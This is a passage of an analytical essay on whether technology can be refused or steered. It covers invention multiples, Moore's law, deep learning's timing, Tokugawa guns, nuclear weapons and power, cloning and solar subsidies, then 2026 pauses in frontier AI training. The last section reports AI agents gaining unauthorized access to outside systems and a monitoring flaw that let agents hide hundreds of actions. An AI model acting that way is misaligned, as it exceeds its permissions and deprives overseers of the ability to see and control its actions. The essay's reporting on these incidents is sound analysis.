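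The long tail suggests that some discoveries are much likelier than others, which Price's simple model rules out. Suppose a fifth of possible inventions are obvious targets that people make three times on average, and the rest are obscure ones that people make 0.1 times on average. Then 62% of the inventions in the history books would be multiples, even though 73% of possible inventions had never been made. Nearly all of the missing inventions would be obscure, and only 5% of the obvious targets would be missing. This agrees with Clancy's image of a trunk and twigs, and Barnett and his co-founders could be right about the largest inventions even if most inventions are a matter of luck.

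"Never made" in these models also means not made during the period modeled. An invention with a steady 2.5% chance of being made each year has a 60% chance of still being missing after 20 years, but only an 8% chance after a century. Calling it close to inevitable may be reasonable for someone who cares about the next century, but not for someone who needs twenty years to prepare for it.

### Separate civilisations

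When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, money, monumental stone buildings, a concept of zero, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys but did not use it for transport. He doubts the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull a cart, because people can push a barrow and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. He relies on a popular blog for the history, though archaeologists agree about the toys. It is less clear whether a barrow would have been worth building for use on mountain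 paths. If it wouldn't have been, the lack of wheeled transport shows that efficient solutions depend on terrain and animals, which is compatible with determinism but makes prediction harder.

Drago's other cases concern timing. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody is known to have made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two millennia. Asterisk adds the hourglass, which needs only blown glass and sand. People were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago and had water clocks long before that, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. An invention's dependencies determine only the earliest date it could appear, and the hourglass appeared more than a thousand years after that date, slightly later than the mechanical clock.

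A single pair of civilisations is a small sample, and Barnett and his co-founders chose the similarities themselves. The Seshat database reduces these problems by recording the same features for hundreds of past societies, century by century. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies in 30 regions on 51 variables, such as population, levels of government and writing. A single scale of complexity captured about three-quarters of the variation between them. Societies with large populations, for example, tended to have officials and written records, whatever their region.

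Turchin's team then tested 17 possible causes of this growth in complexity in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They asked which conditions in one century best predicted a society's size and organisation in the next, after allowing for its earlier level of complexity and influence from other societies. The best predictors were agricultural productivity and military technology, especially the spread of iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This is the result we would expect from Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition.

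The database has serious critics. An earlier paper from the project, published in *Nature* in 2019, claimed that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that its authors had entered "absent" wherever evidence about such gods was missing, which was more than half of the data. The conclusion depended on this choice, and the authors retracted the paper in 2021. The 2022 study asks a different question, but it also relies on thin records for early societies. Predicting something a century ahead also doesn't show what caused it, since rulers who were already building an empire may have bought the horses first.

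Even if the result is right, it concerns how large and organised societies became, not which devices they had to invent. It also gives a big role to geographic luck. No American society could adopt cavalry before Europeans arrived, because horses had died out there thousands of years earlier.

### Why some curves are so smooth

Determinists also point to trends that continue smoothly even though thousands of people contribute to them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Moore's law is regular enough to predict a chip's transistor density quite precisely years ahead. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for decades.

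An experience curve relates cost to production instead of time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built had doubled. If x is the total produced so far, the cost of the next unit is:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, b ≈ 0.32, and a tenfold fall takes about 10.3 doublings. That is about 21 years if total production doubles every two years, or 41 years if it doubles every four.

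When production grows at a constant rate, cost also falls at a constant rate over time, and a graph of it looks just like Moore's law. The same straight line is therefore consistent with three explanations: progress comes with time whatever anyone does, progress depends on production and stops when production stops, or costs fall for some other reason and people then buy more.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer separated these explanations by studying the Second World War, when the American government ordered weapons for military reasons rather than because they had become cheaper. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. If that applies elsewhere, governments and buyers can speed up a technology a good deal by ordering more of it, but they don't fully control the underlying trend.

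Planning also helped sustain Moore's law. A chip factory needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, so a supplier who is years early has no customers and one who is late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published a shared roadmap of what each part would have to deliver and when. The roadmap later became international and lasted until 2016. Firms treated Moore's law as a schedule, which made it partly self-fulfilling.

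Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Companies kept up that pace by adding researchers, and they could have decided not to.

Coordination doesn't fully explain the trend, which had already held for about 25 years before the roadmap. Companies could choose how hard to push, but only within physical limits. Intel once expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by about 2011, but speeds levelled off at less than half of that in the mid-2000s because faster chips would have become too hot. Still, the companies' cooperation shows that fierce competitors can jointly steer a technology when they all profit from the direction, which is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

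People also tend to remember the trends that lasted. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, until Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor. Dafoe himself considers Moore's law and similar trends insufficient evidence about the course of history, which is partly why he turned to the case of Japan.

### Whether deep learning had to arrive when it did

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the basis of today's leading AI systems. Dafoe argues in the same interview that each breakthrough in the field becomes possible once computing is cheap enough. The main ideas for training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive to make them useful. When the price falls far enough, any doctoral student can try such ideas, so somebody is likely to find the one that works.

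Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the experiment costs about $31,000, and after twenty about $1,000, so far more people can afford to try it. The window might therefore last a decade or two, which is short by historical standards but long enough for several changes of government.

Barnett and colleagues offer a more exact example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later, in 2022, and released it in 2023. However, this is one case, and they chose it because the model exists. The supply of chips also depended on human choices, since Nvidia had spent years adapting its products to AI researchers, who were by then important customers.

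Drago puts more weight on particular decisions. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, though it could have kept it secret. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, and he cites as evidence how much experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. The shorter forecasts show that progress surprised the experts, but not how much later it would have come if Google had kept its design secret. The choices probably affected the date, and a shift of some years would fit within Dafoe's window.

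The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned whether the direction was inevitable as well. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks benefited from graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, a team led from Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips. Once neural networks became profitable, manufacturers designed chips for the calculations these networks need, which made it harder to test approaches that need different calculations.

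Dafoe suspects that most claims of this kind of path dependence are overstated, and that the winning technology was usually the more practical one from the start. Settling the question for AI would require spending comparable sums on hardware for a rival approach. But the two arguments are compatible. Cheap computing may have made some form of capable machine learning very likely by the 2010s or 2020s, while the tastes of video game players helped determine its form.

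Recent work on the sources of AI progress gives some support to the idea of a window. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements on small models and found that they explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. A transformer invented in 2000 might have looked like a minor improvement, but by the late 2010s training without it would have been much less efficient, so the date of capable language models depended on this idea as well as on chips.

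Researchers can also predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Dafoe calls these scaling laws his generation's version of Moore's law. But they relate improvement to computing power rather than time, so forecasting progress by year also requires a guess about how much people will spend. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) studied the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. They assumed that developers need computing power to find better algorithms as well as to train models. Under that assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the logarithm of task length also grows half as fast. This relationship could fail if AI systems learn to improve their own algorithms without much extra computing power. Otherwise, investors and governments can change how fast task length grows by changing how many chips developers can buy.

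## Case studies of technologies refused, delayed or redirected

Statistics of invention leave out refusals because they count only what somebody built. Several researchers have therefore looked for technologies that people could have had but turned down, put off or replaced. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has compiled a longer list that runs from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because an unbuilt weapon leaves few traces and historians readily assume that it would never have worked.

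Both collections are hand-picked. AI Impacts' researchers brainstorm, ask around and then choose a promising example. Someone could compile a list of failed refusals the same way, and Barnett and colleagues have started one. Catholic monarchs censored printing presses but could not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Nobody has a full list of the technologies that societies seriously tried to refuse, so nobody knows what share of refusals succeeded. Case studies can show only that a refusal is possible and what conditions surrounded it.

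These case studies are more useful if each covers the same questions: who wanted restraint, how much they gave up, how soon they would otherwise have had it, whether a substitute existed, whether anyone could detect cheating, and how long the restraint lasted.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders landed on the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlock muskets. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for transport and tourism, the island's lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Japanese armies used guns heavily in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa family won those wars, and its government, the shogunate, ruled a mostly peaceful and secluded country from 1603 to 1868.

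The best-known claim that Japan gave up guns comes from Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, who argued in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using them for over 200 years after 1637. Dafoe relies on a similar story. He told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to, until the country had lost the technology.

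Japanese historians have argued against Perrin since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their evidence, much of it from gun registers. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. After a large rebellion in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

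Dafoe's account is partly right. The shogunate did limit who could make guns, and it paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any. Output in the city of Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to no more than about 500 a year by 1700. But some lords evaded the limits. MLIT reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn from the gunsmiths of Kunitomo and then set up a hidden gun works, which produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

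The shogunate had more success in changing what people did with guns. In 1610 it threatened to kill every member of any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one turned down a man it considered selfish. When villagers protested against their lords, they fired guns as signals but not at people, and the lords mostly avoided shooting at them too. This was an example of steering a technology, because people kept their guns but for two centuries aimed them almost entirely at animals.

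Japan went without better guns. Its gunsmiths were still making matchlocks in 1800, about a century after European armies had changed to flintlocks. Better guns would have brought little advantage when there were no wars at home and no attacks from abroad, and the shogunate did not want its lords to rearm.

That changed when foreign navies came closer. The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with steam warships that could move against the wind, showed what their cannon could do, and said he would return with more ships. Fifteen years later, reformers overthrew the shogunate in the Meiji Restoration and set out to learn everything they could from the West. Some Japanese had started earlier, including the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan, who demonstrated Western artillery near the capital in 1841, while Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War.

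The corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition, because Japanese gunmakers stopped innovating when competition stopped and Japan caught up when it returned. But it no longer shows a society refusing a weapon it needed. Japan still needed guns, though the sea protected it well enough that it could go two centuries without better ones. Maas's list also includes the Tokugawa "ban", so some of his other entries may look different once specialists have checked them.

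### Nuclear weapons

Enomoto suspects that Perrin's story fascinated readers in the 1970s because they dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Barnett and his co-founders consider those weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology. No conventional weapon is nearly as powerful, which they argue helps explain why many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread.

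Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people once feared. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which had tested one device, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome may exaggerate what diplomacy achieved.

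The number of abandoned programmes is better evidence. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Only ten states have built a bomb, so between a quarter and a third of these programmes succeeded. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all stopped before they had a weapon.

South Africa is the only state that built its own nuclear bombs and then gave them up. It dismantled six around 1990, as the fighting on its borders was ending and its white minority government was preparing to share power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory by the end of 1996, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. In return, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 have made other countries less likely to give up nuclear weapons.

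Several states that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes had a partial substitute in the United States' promise to defend them. Washington could also threaten to withdraw this protection, as it did with South Korea in the 1970s. If Barnett and his co-founders count a US promise of defence as a substitute, nuclear weapons are no longer the clear example of an irreplaceable technology that they chose. Sweden and Switzerland also gave up their programmes, although they were neutral and had no formal promise of protection.

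Hiding a nuclear weapons programme is difficult but possible. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large and expensive. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure these materials and compare the results with what governments declare. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. But Iraq hid most of its programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and South Africa did not publicly admit to its bombs until 1993.

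Few states have nuclear weapons, but the treaties that restrict them have weakened. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that had tested them by 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The world has about 12,000 warheads, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but China is adding to its stock. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which suggests they had little trust in inspections and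 diplomacy to keep Iran from becoming a nuclear power.

Most governments have refused nuclear weapons, either by giving them up or by never trying to get them, including many that could have built them within a few years. The claim that nobody can forgo a technology with an immediate and overwhelming advantage is therefore false for most countries. It does hold for humanity as a whole, because it took only one government to build the first nuclear weapon.

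### Nuclear power

Governments have also restricted nuclear power. The nuclear power study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) finds that otherwise similar countries made very different choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided the same year to close its reactors, and it shut down the last of them in 2023.

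The United States never banned nuclear power but almost stopped building it. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the only ones completed in the country whose construction began after 1978. AI Impacts puts most of the blame on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. AI Impacts is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or whether the regulators had no reason to care if plants were built.

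Other writers divide the blame differently. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, also blames federal regulation, but emphasises that it treats nuclear power and natural gas unequally. Nuclear plants are expensive to build and cheap to run, and gas plants are the opposite, so high financing costs hurt nuclear power more. American gas generation has more than tripled since 2000, while nuclear generation has stayed level. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, says commercial nuclear power has not lived up to its promises, and wants the government to end nuclear subsidies and much of the regulation. According to Regulation (2025), a Cato Institute magazine, designers made newer reactors larger and more complex by adding protection against core meltdowns and aircraft impacts.

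South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of what they cost in America, so physics alone can't explain the American costs. Part of the difference may come from lost practice. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how reactors at first became cheaper each time total capacity doubled, as aeroplanes had in the 1930s. From about 1970, regulation and protests reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further building. Lost practice is a better explanation for why costs stopped falling than for why they rose ninefold, because American companies were still finishing dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s.

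The restraint on nuclear power may now be weakening. AI companies want more electricity for their data centres than existing grids can supply, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Guerra and Khlaaf warn in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that weaker rules could expose people to more radiation. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* adds that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, too long to keep pace safely with AI. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government has drafted a law that would allow reactors again.

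There was almost no cheating in these cases, because nobody can build a power station in secret. Governments could enforce their rules easily, and the rules lasted as long as voters and regulators supported them.

### Who was tempted

AI Impacts calls nuclear power a temptation worth tens of billions of dollars a year. To estimate the American share, it imagines the country switching a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear under better regulation. If each megawatt-hour were $20 cheaper, the country would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year.

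A saving of $16 billion is about 4% of what Americans pay for electricity, but less than 0.1% of their national income. It would also raise the level of income once, rather than raise the growth rate and leave rivals further behind each year. AI Impacts thinks natural gas would cost about the same, so the direct saving compared with gas would be close to zero. The lives saved matter far more, but no power company could charge for them.

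Germany's choice to close nuclear reactors was costlier for its size. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half its reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths annually. The estimated benefits, mainly less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion. German voters and ministers accepted this trade-off, but most of the harm fell on people who had no say over any particular reactor.

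One form of geoengineering would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain only around $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls.

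Scientists stopped geoengineering at an early stage by making it taboo to publish on the subject. Only one or two papers appeared each year until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and more than 50 appeared in 2009. Environmental groups then blocked two proposed outdoor experiments, and governments declined to use a method that nobody had tested outdoors. This shows that a small group can hold back a technology while it still depends on a few researchers and public grants. The restraint may not last, because in 2025 a British government agency funded small outdoor experiments and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own particles.

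The third study concerns challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that avoiding these trials during the covid pandemic led to 100,000 to a million deaths and cost $1–10 trillion. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that they would have brought vaccines into use one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Both figures assume 720,000 years of life saved for each month gained, so most of the uncertainty is about how much time the trials would have saved. Ethics committees had little reason to hurry, since people blame a committee for a volunteer's death but rarely for a vaccine that arrives late.

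AI Impacts says any one actor may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to question whether its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The doubt is justified, because Pfizer would have sold about as many vaccine doses if its vaccine had come out two months earlier, and a power company that cut its costs might have had to pass the savings on to customers. In all three cases, most of the benefit would have gone to the public, while the people who made the decision would have taken the blame for any harm. The cases show that norms and regulators can stop something that would benefit society, but they don't show that anyone can resist a technology that would quickly make its owner rich or powerful.

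### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported the birth of two cloned monkeys, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. Dozens of countries prohibit human cloning. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding, and the United States has no federal law that specifically forbids it. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

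People have given up little by not cloning humans. With success rates like those, cloning would mean many miscarriages and perhaps sick children, and few doctors would take that risk even if it were legal. Any competitive benefit would also come late, as Barnett and his co-founders point out. A clone of a brilliant engineer would need about 25 years to grow up and train, and might not choose engineering. An investor who could earn 7% a year elsewhere would value each dollar of income 25 years from now at 18 cents today.

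Thirty years without a cloned baby is also weaker evidence of lasting restraint than it seems. If the restraint had a constant 9.5% chance of failing each year, it would still have a 5% chance of lasting thirty years (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the record is consistent with a restraint that will last for centuries, but it doesn't quite rule out one that will probably fail within a decade.

The restraint on heritable gene editing has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent fathers from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the girls had no medical need for the editing. A third edited child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

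He Jiankui ran the experiment in secret, and outsiders learned of it because a journalist found his trial registration and he published videos about the births. He was caught largely because he wanted credit. A doctor who wanted only paying customers would be much harder to detect, because editing an embryo needs only a fertility clinic and modest laboratory equipment. To find the change, an investigator might have to compare the child's DNA with that of both parents.

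A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has prevented regulators from considering any application. Most parents at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can also avoid doing so without editing, by having their embryos tested and choosing a healthy one.

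Companies have nevertheless begun to prepare for heritable editing. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also aims to prevent inherited disease. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. As the method becomes safer, one of the main reasons for refusing it will weaken, and restraint will be harder to maintain over the next few years than it has been so far.

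### Solar power

The cases above all involve holding a technology back. Governments can also steer by pushing one forward, as they did when they bought solar power before it was worth the price.

Engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For decades the cells were so expensive that they mainly powered satellites and remote equipment. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. The law eventually cost German consumers tens of billions of euros. Chinese companies built factories to supply this market, with help from their government. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% for each doubling of total production, from around $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to well under 50 cents by 2020.

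Drago considers the growth of renewable energy one of history's most profound examples of steering. People saw the damage fossil fuels were doing and paid to support a substitute until it could compete. He says renewables now produce close to half of electricity, but that is roughly their share of generating capacity. They produce about a third of electricity, and much of that comes from hydroelectric dams, which are older than the climate movement.

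Dafoe suspects that most claims of path dependence are overstated, and he gave 80,000 Hours the example of solar power. He is unsure how much earlier it could have succeeded, which a rough calculation can help estimate.

The world had about 1.2 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2000 and about 40 at the end of 2010, so the total grew by some 42% a year. Suppose that without that decade's subsidies it had grown by only 15% a year. It would then have taken ln(40 ÷ 1.2) ÷ ln 1.15 ≈ 25 years to reach 40 gigawatts, 15 years longer than it did. If costs depend only on total production, panels would also have reached their 2010 price 15 years later.

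But if only about half of the fall came from production and the rest came with time, as with American weapons in the Second World War, the subsidies saved much less time.

| Assumed yearly growth without the subsidies | Years gained if all of the cost fall came from production | Years gained if half of it came with time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 6 |
| 15% | 15 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 3 |

Sales grew by around 20% a year in the 1990s, when Japan was already paying for rooftop panels, so growth without any subsidies would probably have been slower. This decade of subsidies alone seems most likely to have gained roughly 4 to 15 years, and earlier and later support may have added to that. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually without any help, since satellites and remote sites already provided a small market, but the calculation can't be used to test this.

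Germany's solar subsidies didn't depend on every country taking part. Countries that paid nothing could still buy the cheaper panels, which was unfair to the German consumers who funded the subsidies but helped the technology spread. Germany could also cut the subsidies without making panels expensive again, whereas a ban stops working when governments stop enforcing it.

### Substitutes and slow advantages

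Barnett and his co-founders hold that societies can forgo a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantage is slow to arrive. Fewer of the five cases really test this rule than one might expect.

| Case | Who wanted restraint or change | Advantage at stake | Substitutes | Could others detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better firearms in Japan | The shogunate | Small until foreign warships came | Older guns | Only partly | About two centuries, ended by foreign pressure |
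| Nuclear weapons | Most states, and the existing nuclear powers | Very large and immediate | Protection by an ally, for some | Usually, but sometimes late | Nine nuclear powers after 80 years |
| Nuclear power | Protest movements, voters, regulators | Under 0.1% of national income in the United States | Coal and gas | Yes | Bans or little building for 35 years or more in some countries, now weakening |
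| Cloning and gene editing | Scientists, doctors, governments | Decades away | Embryo testing, for most inherited diseases | Poorly | No known clones in 30 years, and three known gene-edited children |
| Solar power | Governments and environmental movements | Cheap, clean electricity sooner | Coal, gas and nuclear power, at first far cheaper | Did not matter | Cheap panels perhaps 4 to 15 years sooner |

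Restraint in Japan, on nuclear power and on cloning is consistent with determinism, because the people who held back gave up little or had an alternative, so these cases are weak evidence against it. They are also weak evidence for it, because they don't show what would have happened if the advantage had been large. Nuclear weapons are the only case of restraint with an immediate and very large advantage. Most states held back from them but some did not, so both sides can cite the case, and one case can't settle a general rule.

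The rule also leaves out how easy a technology is to detect. Smugglers could carry a machine's design in their heads, and anyone could copy encryption software in seconds, so governments had little chance of containing either. A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to hide. This difference may explain the failures Barnett and his co-founders list at least as well as the lack of substitutes does. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear power station is easy to recognise early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI system may look like one updating a search engine.

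Solar power shows another problem with the rule, which doesn't account for a society's ability to create substitutes. Coal had no good clean rival in 1990, and it has one now partly because governments paid for it. A society that can't refuse a technology today may therefore be able to refuse it later if it first makes the alternative cheaper. Drago wants developers to do this with AI by building systems that help people work before others build systems that replace workers. It is unknown whether such tools could keep up with full automation, and the subsidies for solar power took decades to work.

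Maas found that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. The first two conditions apply much less to AI, since many companies compete and already sell each generation of models. AI Impacts adds that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by most developers would not be enough.

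## The record of attempts to steer frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People have tried to slow or redirect its development since at least 2023, and the outcomes of several attempts from 2026 are not yet known. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, because outsiders seldom know when a company starts or stops training a model.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including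 Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk had founded the AI company xAI that March, and Google and Anthropic kept training models to compete with GPT-4.

Even so, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the following six months. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The gap wasn't an example of steering, even though the release dates alone might suggest that the pause had happened, because the companies spent those months buying chips and preparing larger models and didn't write the shared rules.

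### Companies that stopped themselves

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. That promise lasted until February 2026, when the third version of the policy removed the commitment to pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Dafoe's theory of competition predicts this kind of retreat.

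The headline soon looked premature. In the next seven months, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted parts of their training, mostly after AI agents in training or testing had gained access to outside computer systems without permission. They paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers call these tasks and the software they run in "environments". OpenAI described its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

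| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What the company did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Rebuilt its review process and repaired faulty environments |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring |
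| Anthropic, August 2026 | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Built software to detect escape attempts |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Set AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found |

These measures took staff, time and computing power. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

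Most work went on, however. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose development it had partly delayed. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause. Two of the strongest competitors had therefore slowed down at about the same time, though neither said it had done so by agreement. Chinese developers kept going. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the two months to late August a breakout period for open models and judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

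OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the 11-day pause was long enough.

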